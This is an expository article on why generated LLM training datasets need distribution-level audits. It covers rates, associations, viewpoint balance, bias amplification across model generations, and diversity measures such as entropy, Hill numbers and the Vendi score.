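# Properties of generated datasets that reading single examples does not reveal

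## What reading one example at a time can and cannot establish

Large language models learn from examples of text, and people used to write nearly all of them. These examples included the web pages and books used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the sample answers used in post-training, the shorter stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models now write many of the examples, and a set of examples written by a model is called a generated dataset. Generated data costs far less than human writing, and for prompts paired with good answers it is often better. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that strong models now write higher-quality answers than most people can at scale.

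A developer typically starts with a strong model, the teacher, and a list of prompts, which a model may have expanded from a small seed set. The teacher samples its answer to each prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. The same prompt can therefore give different answers, and the sampling settings control how often unlikely ones appear. After filters remove bad answers, the developer fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the rest, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher for models that work at a computer's command line. The filters removed prompts that shared a 14-gram (a run of fourteen consecutive units of text) with the test questions, responses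 that leaked an identity, and responses containing Chinese characters. The developers also tried keeping only attempts that passed their tests. Each of these filters applies to one item at a time, without comparing it with other items in the dataset.

Models supply judgments as well as text. A reward is a number that scores an output, and reinforcement learning pushes a model towards outputs with higher rewards. The reward can come from a mechanical check, such as a test suite, or from a reward model, which learns to score answers from many pairs labelled with which answer is better. By Lambert's figures, a human judgment costs a dollar or more, and a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Problems in synthetic data are therefore hard to notice by reading single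 items, because few items are obviously wrong and the errors are in the same direction throughout the dataset.

Developers typically generate the data before training starts and then treat it as a fixed dataset, as *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes. Everything the teacher will pass to the student is therefore in a file that people can open before training, which makes it a natural place to look. Optimists about generated data go further, arguing that because developers design the whole pipeline, they could in principle audit everything a model has read and leave out whatever they do not want it to learn, which nobody can do with a scrape of the web. The same transfer from teacher to student is central to iterated distillation and amplification, a family of proposals. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one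 such method, which combines solutions to easy subproblems into a training signal for hard ones.

On-policy distillation is an exception. The student writes the text during training while the teacher scores it token by token, so no finished file exists before training. Lambert lists several leading open models that use some form of this method.

The file is also very large. Alpaca, an early generated dataset from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has on the order of 10 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 57 years of reading nonstop to finish OpenThoughts 3. In practice, people read a sample and have a model judge the rest one by one. Both are forms of example-level review, in which each example is judged without comparison to the others.

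### Properties of items and properties of sets

Computer security research formally distinguishes properties that can be checked one run at a time from properties that can't. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set $T$ of all its possible runs, or traces. A trace property is a set $P$ of allowed runs, and a system satisfies it when every run is allowed, $T \subseteq P$. An example is "never write to the network after reading a file." A hyperproperty is a set $H$ of allowed *systems*, and a system satisfies it when $T \in H$. The paper's simplest example is a limit on mean response time over all runs. A single run can't show whether the system meets this limit, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how slow the others are. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews the field that has since grown from this idea.

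The same definitions apply to datasets if "run" is replaced with "training example", except that a dataset is a list rather than a set, because it can contain the same example many times and the copies affect training. A property is example-level if there is a fixed rule about single examples such that the dataset has the property exactly when every example obeys the rule. A distribution-level property is a feature of the whole dataset that can't be determined from any single example.

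Many of the properties developers care about can be checked one example at a time. A reviewer who checks every item without error can establish that no item contains a working password, that every program runs, and that every sum is right, and no statistic can do this better. Each prompt can also be compared with a fixed list of test questions this way, because the list doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. Deduplication can't be done one example at a time because it compares the items with one another.

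Judging items one at a time also shows the developer which ones to delete. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gives this as a reason to score samples individually, since an auditor can discard the low-scoring ones and keep a better dataset. A single number for the distance between the real and generated distributions does not show which samples are at fault.

### The argument

The case against relying on example-level review alone has three premises and an intermediate step.

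1. The reviewer applies a rule to each item alone.
2. Many different items pass.
3. So any mixture of passing items passes, in whatever proportions.
4. What a model learns depends on the mixture.

A reviewer can therefore accept every example in two datasets, and the student models trained on them can still behave differently, one of them in a way the reviewer would not have approved.

A rule that judges items one at a time must accept any mixture of the items it passes. Suppose the requirement is that at most 1% of items mention a certain brand. A dataset with one mention in a hundred items is acceptable, so the rule has to pass the item with the mention. But then it also passes a dataset made up only of that item, where every item mentions the brand. No rule about single items can therefore enforce exactly the 1% limit.

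The claim about mixtures is empirical, though there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy. For a given prompt, with $\hat q(z)$ the share of training examples that give answer $z$ and $p(z)$ the student's probability for it, the loss is

$$L(p) = -\sum_z \hat q(z)\log p(z).$$

If 70% of the examples for a prompt have the answer A and 30% have the answer B, the loss is lowest when the student gives A with probability 0.7. Lambert states the general form, in which cross-entropy equals a term that depends only on the teacher plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student (a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's), so minimising cross-entropy also minimises the divergence. A real student never reaches the minimum for each prompt separately. It generalises from prompt to prompt, and this generalisation causes the surprises.

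Researchers broadly agree that the proportions of whole sources in a dataset matter. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, call the ratios between domains a "first-order concern" and report that their mixing method beat training without mixing by 11.6% on downstream tasks. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) also treats the effect as established.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides finer-grained evidence from Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its developers released all the training data, including model-written sets for skills such as maths and code. About 11,000 of the training prompts come from a dataset that teaches the model to push back on false premises. Roughly 250 of those ask when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The answers correctly reject the claim, so any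 reviewer would pass every one of these examples. But the trained model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did invent.

To find out whether the 250 items were responsible for the false denials, Murray and colleagues trained models with varying numbers of these rejections and varying numbers of examples that correctly accepted true attributions. False denials fell when they removed rejections, and also when they added acceptances and left the rejections in. The second result matters more for the argument because it shows that the effect of the same items, each still correct, depended on the other examples in the training data. Removing the rest of the pushback dataset also lowered the general rate of denial, so even someone who had read all 250 items as a group would have missed part of the cause.

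The tracing covers only supervised fine-tuning and single-turn conversations, and preliminary results suggest that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen behaviours learned in fine-tuning. The same paper also found odd behaviour in closed models. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Imbalanced data is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the supporting experiments used Tülu 3, not the closed models.

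### A reviewer who remembers

In practice, reviewers remember earlier items, so someone who has just seen the same surname in four stories will probably notice the repetition.

Strictly, this gives up the premise that each item gets a verdict alone, so it is less a rebuttal than a proposal for a different kind of review. The question is how well it works, and sampling sets a first limit. Suppose a tic (a word, name, phrase or construction that a model uses far more often than people do) appears in 2% of the items, and someone with a perfect memory reads 50 of them at random. One sighting tells this reader nothing, because a story has to use some surname. The chance of two or more is

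$$1 - 0.98^{50} - 50 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{49} \approx 0.26.$$

About three times in four, then, the reader has nothing to notice, although a dataset of 100,000 items would contain the tic 2,000 times. A reader of 200 items would have something to notice 91% of the time, so reading more helps with a tic this common. It helps much less with rarer things. Of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's data, 220 teach the model who made it. The model has a habit of claiming that Ai2 built other companies' models too, which Murray and colleagues traced to these 220 prompts. A reader of 200 random items would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

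People are also unreliable at remembering how often something has appeared. When they search for a target, they miss it far more often once it becomes rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings of this effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Rarity can also lead people to call more things a target, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes how the direction depends partly on whether they get feedback. So remembering earlier items can change the rule a reviewer applies to later ones without producing any estimate of a rate. These findings come from visual tasks, and applying them to reading text is a guess.

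A model with a long context window can hold hundreds of examples at once, but most models tested in *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) did poorly on questions about the whole set. *Oolong* filled the context with items that are easy to classify singly and asked, for example, which label is most frequent or how many items carry a given label. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, even though a count that missed by one still earned three quarters of the credit. The bottleneck was finding and aggregating the relevant items, not labelling them. Telling GPT-5-nano to reason harder helped only on short inputs. Even 128,000 tokens holds fewer than 700 examples of Alpaca's average length.

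Scores have risen since. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites 59% for a frontier model that reads each document whole, averaged over lengths from a thousand to four million tokens, and 72% for a coding agent on the same questions. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still described the benchmark's synthetic half as unsaturated by frontier models. The frontier model tested there, GPT-5.4, is no longer the newest, and this limit may well be temporary, but even a model that counted perfectly would need something to compare its count with.

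### A stricter rule

If a feature is harmful in bulk, why not ban it outright?

Removing individual items sometimes works, and it would have worked in the invention case. Murray and colleagues found that with the troublesome items removed, the model still rejected false attributions more than 90% of the time. But someone had to know which 250 of the 940,000 items to remove, and the reason for removing them came from the trained model's behaviour, because nothing in the text of any of them gives one.

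A ban also sets the rate to zero, which is seldom the rate anyone wants. People do use the word "elucidate", and a student model trained without it would be odd in a new way. A stricter rule narrows the range of items that pass, but those items can still form an unacceptable mixture unless the range is so narrow that every possible mixture is acceptable. A dataset that narrow has probably lost the variety that made it worth generating.

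Strict rules can also skew a dataset. Clarkson and Schneider prove that discarding some of a system's possible runs can never break a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. Similarly, filtering a dataset of correct answers leaves the remaining answers correct but can easily change their distribution. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and a quality check passes 90% of the short ones and 45% of the long ones. Two-thirds of the surviving answers are then short, even though each decision to keep or discard an answer was defensible. Some developers filter lightly for this reason. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes removing only documents of extreme length, to drop gross errors without changing the distribution much.

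### Labels that someone tallies

The best defense of single-item review is that its results can be added up. A model can label each example, for instance by topic, tone or whether it refuses, and ordinary code can then count the labels. Bertsch and colleagues mention this as the obvious way to get around their own benchmark.

The reply is correct, and it describes a dataset audit, in which people label examples one at a time and then count the labels to reach a finding.

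Murray and colleagues built a tool of this kind, called TURF. A model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every response. TURF turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" are counted together. Given a faulty response, it retrieves the 1,000 training descriptions closest to the fault and counts which kinds of prompt they came with. Tülu 3, for example, tended to answer in code when nobody had asked for it. Of the 1,000 descriptions retrieved for that fault, 831 came with prompts that used highly formal vocabulary. One such word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

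A tally covers only the properties that someone chose to label. If nobody labeled examples for formal vocabulary, the tally won't show how common it is. TURF avoids this problem by having a model write free-form descriptions, but it needs a known fault to start from. A count also means little without a reference dataset or stated target to compare it with. Labeling content doesn't help with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

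### Five kinds of distribution-level property

What an audit has to compute depends on the kind of property it is after.

- The rate of a feature: one prompt in about 4,300 in Tülu 3's data concerns who made the model.
- An association between features: in one of Tülu 3's maths datasets 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, against 0.07% in the others, and 65% of its responses call a software tool that the finished model does not have.
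- Similarity among items: ten thousand word problems can all be correct and all be the same problem with the names changed.
- Absence: a set of medical questions contains no patient over sixty.
- Change across generations: each model's stories use fewer dialect words than those of the model whose output it trained on.

A dataset can match its target rates and still contain unwanted associations. For example, half the characters in a set of stories may be women and half may be doctors, as intended, while none of the women are doctors. The LaTeX association made Tülu 3 less accurate. When Murray and colleagues rewrote maths questions in LaTeX without changing their content, the model used the missing tool 50% more often and got more answers wrong because it made up the tool's output.

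Similarity is a property of pairs of items, and 100,000 items make about five billion pairs. A dataset can have too little similarity as well as too much. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses the example of the Enron corpus, a collection of real company email. A model that generates each message independently may produce emails that each look right but lose the recurring names and near-duplicates found in the real collection.

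Absence is a rate of zero, but it needs separate treatment because there is no example to find. Someone has to notice what is missing by comparing the dataset with a reference or with their own knowledge of what should be there. Change across generations is even harder to detect because it is a property of a series of datasets. A complete audit of any one dataset cannot show it, and an auditor who did not keep the earlier datasets has nothing to compare it with. At its worst, this drift is model collapse, the degradation that can set in when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

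## The balance of topics and viewpoints

The topics and viewpoints of examples are among the easiest properties of a generated dataset to count. Topic balance is the share of examples on each topic. If $n_t$ of $n$ examples concern topic $t$, that topic's share is $p(t) = n_t/n$. Viewpoint balance is the share of each stance among the examples on one topic, written $p(s \mid t)$. A stance can be a position on a policy, a party leaning, or an answer to a disputed question. A share is skewed if it differs from a reference share $q$, which someone has to choose.

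### Balanced against what?

Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 short answers to the question "Is genetically modified food safe to eat?" and answers yes in 700 of them. The target figures below are invented.

| Reference | Target share of "yes" | Verdict on a dataset with 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the population | 40% | 30 points too high |
| Survey of specialists | 90% | 20 points too low |
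| Essays that users request on each side | 70% | balanced |
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too high |
| Stated policy: give the scientific consensus | 100% | 30 points too low |

Which row to use depends on what the student is for. A developer who wants simulated survey respondents needs the dataset to match the population's views, including the mistaken ones. Matching users' demand suits a writing assistant, though it reproduces any skew in the requests. Equal shares need no survey, but they depend on how many sides the developer counts. Adding a third stance, such as "safe, but shops should label it", lowers the target for a plain yes from a half to a third.

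AI companies tend to measure political bias against a stated policy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers against the company's published rules on objectivity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a list of behaviours that includes neutral terminology and no unsolicited political opinions, and notes that political bias has no agreed definition. Bias can also be measured by users' perceptions. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discuss contentious topics. A model could meet its developer's policy and still seem biased to users.

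Viewpoints should not always get equal shares, because some imbalance reflects the facts. For example, half of a dataset's answers should not say that vaccines cause autism. Where a question has a settled answer, every response should give it, and a reviewer can catch each wrong answer by reading it alone. Balance across the dataset matters only where more than one answer is acceptable. Many political questions are partly of each kind. How many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates is an empirical question, but how to weigh those jobs against better pay is not. The choice of topics can also skew a dataset, even when every example is accurate. A dataset would be badly skewed if its only reports about immigrants were a thousand accurate reports of crimes by immigrants.

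The same objection applies to demographics. If nine in ten of a country's nurses are women, should nine in ten generated nurses be women? *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) separates two goals. Its generator learns to imitate the original records, and an extra term in the loss penalises violations of statistical parity, the condition that an outcome is equally common in each group. Imitation suits a simulated census, while parity might suit training data for a model that screens job applicants. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, use equal shares as the target in their experiments but warn that no distribution is a neutral choice of the best demographic mixture for a task. An auditor can measure a dataset's distance from a reference very precisely, but choosing the reference is a judgment that the auditor should write down.

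### A total that hides two skews

Even with an agreed reference, an overall share can mislead. Take a dataset with 1,000 essays on immigration and 1,000 on gun control, and let the target be an even split. On immigration, 800 essays lean left and 200 lean right. On gun control the numbers are reversed. The overall left-leaning share is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

so the dataset looks perfectly balanced. A student that fits it closely will argue the left's case four times in five when someone asks about immigration and the right's case four times in five when someone asks about guns. No user ever receives the average.

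The overall split can also change when the mix of views within each topic does not. Dropping half of the gun-control essays at random raises the left-leaning share to 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. A developer who saw only that figure might restore the even split by adding 300 right-leaning essays on gun control. The total would then be 900 to 900, but the right-leaning share of the gun-control essays would have risen from 80% to 87.5%.

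A better summary compares shares within each topic and only then combines them, for instance

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\bigl|\,p(s \mid t) - q(s \mid t)\,\bigr|,$$

which comes to 30 percentage points for the original 2,000 essays. Squaring the differences also stops them from cancelling. The price is that chance differences no longer cancel either. If a fair coin decided the stance of every essay and each topic had only ten essays, $D$ would still average about 12 points, so a raw value means little until someone works out the value that chance alone would produce.

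Splitting a dataset by topic may not reveal every imbalance. Within immigration, essays on asylum and essays on work visas could lean in opposite directions, and formally worded prompts could get different answers from casual ones. Each further split leaves fewer examples per group.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's published estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company says the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If, hypothetically, one response in a thousand answered such a question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of those answers. The estimate covers all ChatGPT traffic, so it is a poor measure of how often responses are biased when politics comes up.

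### Positions, framing, arguments and omissions

A dataset can contain equal numbers of essays for and against a policy and still be skewed in ways that counting stances does not detect. In a set of 100 generated essays on rent control, 50 in favour and 50 against, all 100 might call landlords "speculators", and none might mention building more homes. The essays in favour might cite research while those against rely on anecdotes. Each of these skews needs its own measurement.

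Researchers who study slant in journalism make similar distinctions. *IndiVec* (2024) prompts a language model to label news text for its wording and tone, the sources it cites, how evenly it covers each side, the agenda its framing serves, and any slant in the examples it picks. Of the five categories in OpenAI's evaluation, only presenting political opinions as the model's own is mainly about the position a model takes. The other four are dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, covering one side more than the other without being asked to, and refusing without a valid reason.

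Framing is often a choice between words for the same thing, which makes it fairly easy to count. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on news articles and had it write new versions of them. One original, from a source rated left-leaning, refers to "undocumented immigrants", while the generated versions use "illegal immigrants" throughout. Their classifier for political leaning gave the first generated version a 99.6% probability of being centrist, so an audit that counted only that label would have missed the change of wording. The change is clear, but the generated text repeats whole sentences many times, which makes it weak evidence for the paper's reading of its argument as favourable to Trump.

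To compare the strength of arguments, an auditor needs matched examples from both sides. Anthropic's evaluation creates them by sending a model paired prompts on the same topic from opposing perspectives. A grader then checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's healthcare policy and a few bullet points for the other's, even if every sentence were true. The evaluation has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

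These figures describe model outputs from late 2025, not training data. The grader was itself a Claude model, though it agreed with a GPT-5 grader on 92% of judgments, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that included instructions for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no system prompt. A lopsided pair presumably lowers a model's score whichever side the model favours, so opposite leanings can't cancel, and Llama 4's score of 66% doesn't show which way it leans or whether it leans the same way on every topic.

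A generated dataset seldom contains both prompts in such a pair. An auditor can send paired prompts to the teacher, but this tests only the teacher, and the dataset also reflects prompt selection and filtering. To test the dataset itself, the auditor can group its examples by topic and compare the answers on each side, although the prompts will not be matched.

Finding the topics missing from a dataset requires checking it against a list, and the check cannot detect a subject that the list also leaves out. OpenAI drew its 100 topics from US party platforms and prominent cultural issues, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A list built for American politics will leave out most of what people elsewhere argue about. Anthropic gave all its topics equal weight and concedes that an ideal evaluation might weight them by how much they matter to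 the public.

### Skews measured in generated text

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine language models write 56,700 news articles from the descriptions of 2,100 articles written by people. Since both sets cover the same stories, a difference in slant should come from how the models write, not from the topics. Models tuned to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias and differed markedly from base models, which have had only pre-training.

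Trhlik and Stenetorp also used language models to classify the articles, and found political bias in the classifications too. In any audit where a model labels stances, a labelling model with the same bias as the teacher may label slanted articles as neutral, making an unbalanced dataset appear balanced.

Model-written personas, short profiles of imaginary people, help show where a skew enters a dataset. Researchers use them to simulate surveys, and developers use them to vary training prompts. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas. They started with 1,000 profiles per US state, drawn from census data without using a model, so that the combinations of age, sex, race and state matched the population. In the next version, a model added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed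 categories. A further version added subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, and in the freest version the model described the person in its own words. A language model then read each persona and answered questions as that person.

The more of a persona the model had written, the further left the simulated votes shifted. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast the votes, the bare census profiles came closest to the actual 2024 presidential result, while the free descriptions produced a Democratic win in every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, even though the models' training data probably included those results. Li and colleagues scored each simulation as $1 - W(\hat p, p)$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into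 the other. For a vote between two candidates, $W$ is the gap between the simulated and actual shares, so a simulated 60% against an actual 48% scores 0.88.

The personas' age, sex, race and state had the same shares in every version, so an auditor who checked only those would have approved them all. The skew came from the details the model added. Within each comparison, the same model cast the votes for every version, so its own leaning can't easily explain the differences between them. Other voting models gave similar results, except for the chat model Yi-34B, which leaned strongly to the right. This suggests that the direction depends on the model and can't be assumed in advance.

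The pattern extended beyond politics. On 20 questions about subjects such as cars and films, personas with more generated content preferred expensive green cars to cheaper ones, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers to these questions, so they could show the drift but not measure its error. They did have the public's answers to 500 questions from real US opinion surveys, and how closely the personas matched those answers again depended on the kind of persona.

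They also examined the personas' text, which is a direct measurement of the dataset. The tone became more positive as the models added more detail. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent in the free descriptions, while words for hardship or social difficulty were absent. Li and colleagues suggest that this cheerfulness helps explain the skewed opinions. It may, but positivity and the amount of generated detail increased together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The absence of hardship would matter even if it didn't affect votes, because a real population includes people whose lives are going badly.

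Extra detail does not always make the simulated answers worse. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of preferences about design choices, found very similar results with generic personas that had no features and elaborate ones based on real participants. With the generic personas, the distributions of simulated answers differed from the real ones in 46% of tasks, which was not significantly different from the baseline. The details in the elaborate personas described real people, whereas Li and colleagues let the model invent them, which may be why no extra drift appeared. Whatever the reason, the amount of detail in a persona is weak evidence that its opinions are representative.

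### What students inherit

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) found that student models do not simply copy their teachers' leanings, so testing the teacher is not enough. The study used the Alpaca prompts, which are ordinary requests with no political or demographic aim, and collected answers from two models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. It then trained three students on each set of answers and measured the students' outputs on tests of stereotyping, toxicity and other traits.

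Overall social bias scores shifted by up to 36%, and some individual scores shifted more. When Llama 2 13B trained on answers from a smaller Llama 2 model, its disability bias score rose from 7.71% to 13.88%. But some students became less biased after training on answers from a teacher with higher bias scores than their own. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings. Shimabucoro and colleagues cite a possible reason from earlier work, that any fine-tuning on useful answers can make a model forget some of its safety training. If so, the damage would come from what the dataset lacks, and counting its toxic sentences would not predict the result.

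The students picked up preferences between answers more predictably. When judging pairs of answers, students trained on another model's text agreed with that model's choices up to 13.2% more often than before training. After training on Llama 2's answers, Mixtral chose the Llama-based answer 4.4 percentage points more often, and its agreement with human judges fell by almost ten points, to 57%. If that student then selects examples for the next dataset, its new preferences will affect which ones are kept.

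A balanced dataset does not guarantee a balanced student either. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) notes that a generated tabular dataset can seem fair while a model trained on it still makes unfair predictions. A student's earlier training also affects its output. Wang and colleagues, for example, began by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,518 human-written articles, 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and the share of its output classified as right-leaning rose from 46.8% to 53.7%.

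### Skews that feed on themselves

When one student's output becomes the next student's training data, an imbalance can grow. Wyllie and colleagues followed sequences of image generators and classifiers trained on photographs of faces, tracking both the composition of the generated images and the classifiers' decisions. The sequences converged towards the majority. In one experiment, where models supplied both the images and their labels, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Wyllie and colleagues then tried to fill each training batch with equal numbers from every group. This reduced the unfairness, but the images came from a limited pool. If the pool held too few from some group, random images filled the remaining places, and those mostly showed the majority.

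Wang and colleagues trained a series of GPT-2 models on political articles, with each new model trained only on articles generated by the one before it. They classified the generated articles by political leaning. The right-leaning share rose from 53.7% in the first set to 67.6% six rounds later, then levelled off. Keeping a random 10% of the human articles in the training data every round held the share to 41.9% by the tenth round, and keeping all earlier data held it to 42.7%.

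Two features of the design probably inflate the rise. First, the models always chose the most probable next token. If a model gives a right-leaning phrase a probability of 55% and a left-leaning one 45%, this rule produces the right-leaning phrase every time, whereas random sampling would roughly keep the original split. *Data Feedback Loops*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of cycle, found that amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data, and text generated by this rule does not. Second, the classifier was trained on real journalism, labelled by the outlet's leaning, but by the last rounds it was applied to largely incoherent text.

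A second run shows how the choice of reference affects the conclusion in a real dataset. Wang and colleagues used only human articles from centrist outlets and kept 10% of them in each round. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, which they count as a failure to stop the amplification. That is correct if the reference is the first model's output. But if the reference is the human data, which came entirely from centrist outlets, the later output was closer to it than the earlier output.

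The most recent of these studies, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), concerns gender and occupation. Proskurina and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies that it had completed from human-written openings. The starting data had 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions, but the numbers of men and women within a profession could still be very unequal. They tested the trained model on human-written biographies, asking it to pick the right profession from two options, and compared how often it was right about men and about women in each profession. Their combined score averages the squares of these gaps so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. Over successive rounds, the gaps increasingly favoured women among nurses and men among professors. The study did not measure the gender skew of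 the generated biographies.

The score for gender gaps rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. Over the five rounds, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, so a developer watching only perplexity would have seen progress. But Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's own training data, and generated text may simply be easier to predict. The result on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 32% by the fifth round, but it had barely moved after the first, so a developer relying on that test would have noticed a problem late.

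In a variant where the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, close to where it began. By then, the model's accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it scored 25% on the knowledge test, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A low gap can therefore mean that a model has become equally bad at recognising everyone, which an auditor who checks the gap score but not the accuracy would mistake for an improvement.

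## Diversity and how to measure it

A generated dataset can have the intended share of every topic and viewpoint and still repeat itself within each one. Its diversity is how much its items differ from one another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) splits diversity into variety, balance and disparity, a division that other fields have used for years. Variety is the number of types, such as the number of different plots in a set of stories. Balance, or evenness, is how close the types are to having equal shares. Disparity is how different the types are from one another, so fifty bank-robbery plots have less disparity than fifty plots from fifty genres. Diversity scores combine these components in different ways, so which of two datasets looks more diverse can depend on the score used.

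### Measures computed on ten answers

Suppose a teacher model answers "Write a metaphor about time" ten times. Six answers compare time to a river, two to an ocean and two to a thief, so the variety is 3 and the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Shannon entropy combines variety and evenness:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.95.$$

The exponential of H = 0.95 is easier to interpret than H itself. It is $e^H = 2.59$, which means that the answers are as diverse as 2.59 equally common types would be. Ecologists call this an effective number of types. It equals the actual number of types when all shares are equal and falls towards 1 as one type's share approaches 100%.

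Collision probability, also called Simpson's index, is the chance that two random draws from the dataset have the same type (the same item can come up twice):

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44.$$

Its inverse, 2.27, is another effective number. It is smaller than 2.59 because squaring a small share makes it tiny, so rare types add little. Both belong to a family called the Hill numbers,

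$$D_q = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^q\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)},$$

in which a higher order $q$ gives rare types less weight. Order 0 counts the types, the limit at order 1 is $e^H$, and order 2 is $1/C$. As $q$ grows without limit, $D_q$ approaches one over the largest share, which is 1.67 here.

None of these numbers depends on what the types are. Rivers and oceans are both bodies of water, but replacing the two ocean metaphors with two about a courtroom would leave every value the same. To include disparity, someone has to say how similar the types are. Let the similarity $k$ be 0.8 between river and ocean, 0 between the thief and either of them, and 1 between answers of the same type. Rao's quadratic entropy is the average dissimilarity, $d = 1 - k$, of two random draws:

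$$Q = \sum_{i,j} p_i p_j d_{ij} = 2\,(0.12 \times 0.2 + 0.12 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 1) = 0.37.$$

It would be 0.56 if the river and the ocean were completely different.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turned similarity into an effective number. For $n$ items, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of their similarities. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ show how the variation among the items divides into independent directions. They are never negative and sum to one, provided that $K$ is positive semidefinite, a condition that always holds when the similarities are inner products of embeddings. The score uses the eigenvalues in place of shares:

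$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

For the ten metaphors, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.742, 0.200 and 0.058. The largest reflects what the river and the ocean have in common, the smallest reflects the difference between them, and the thief's share is still 0.2. The Vendi score is 2.03. It would be 2.59 if the river and the ocean were completely different and 1.65 if they were the same. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so users can also choose how much weight to give rare kinds of item.

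Calculating the eigenvalues of an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, which is impractical for a large dataset. If each example's embedding has $d$ numbers, a smaller $d \times d$ matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the time grows only in proportion to $n$.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose two datasets each contain 100 metaphors. In dataset A, 60 metaphors use a river and the other 40 each use a comparison that appears only once. In dataset B, five comparisons appear 20 times each. For now, we assume that different comparisons have a similarity of zero.

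| Measure | A | B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 41 | 5 | A |
| Exponential of entropy | 8.6 | 5 | A |
| Inverse collision probability | 2.7 | 5 | B |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.64 | 0.80 | B |

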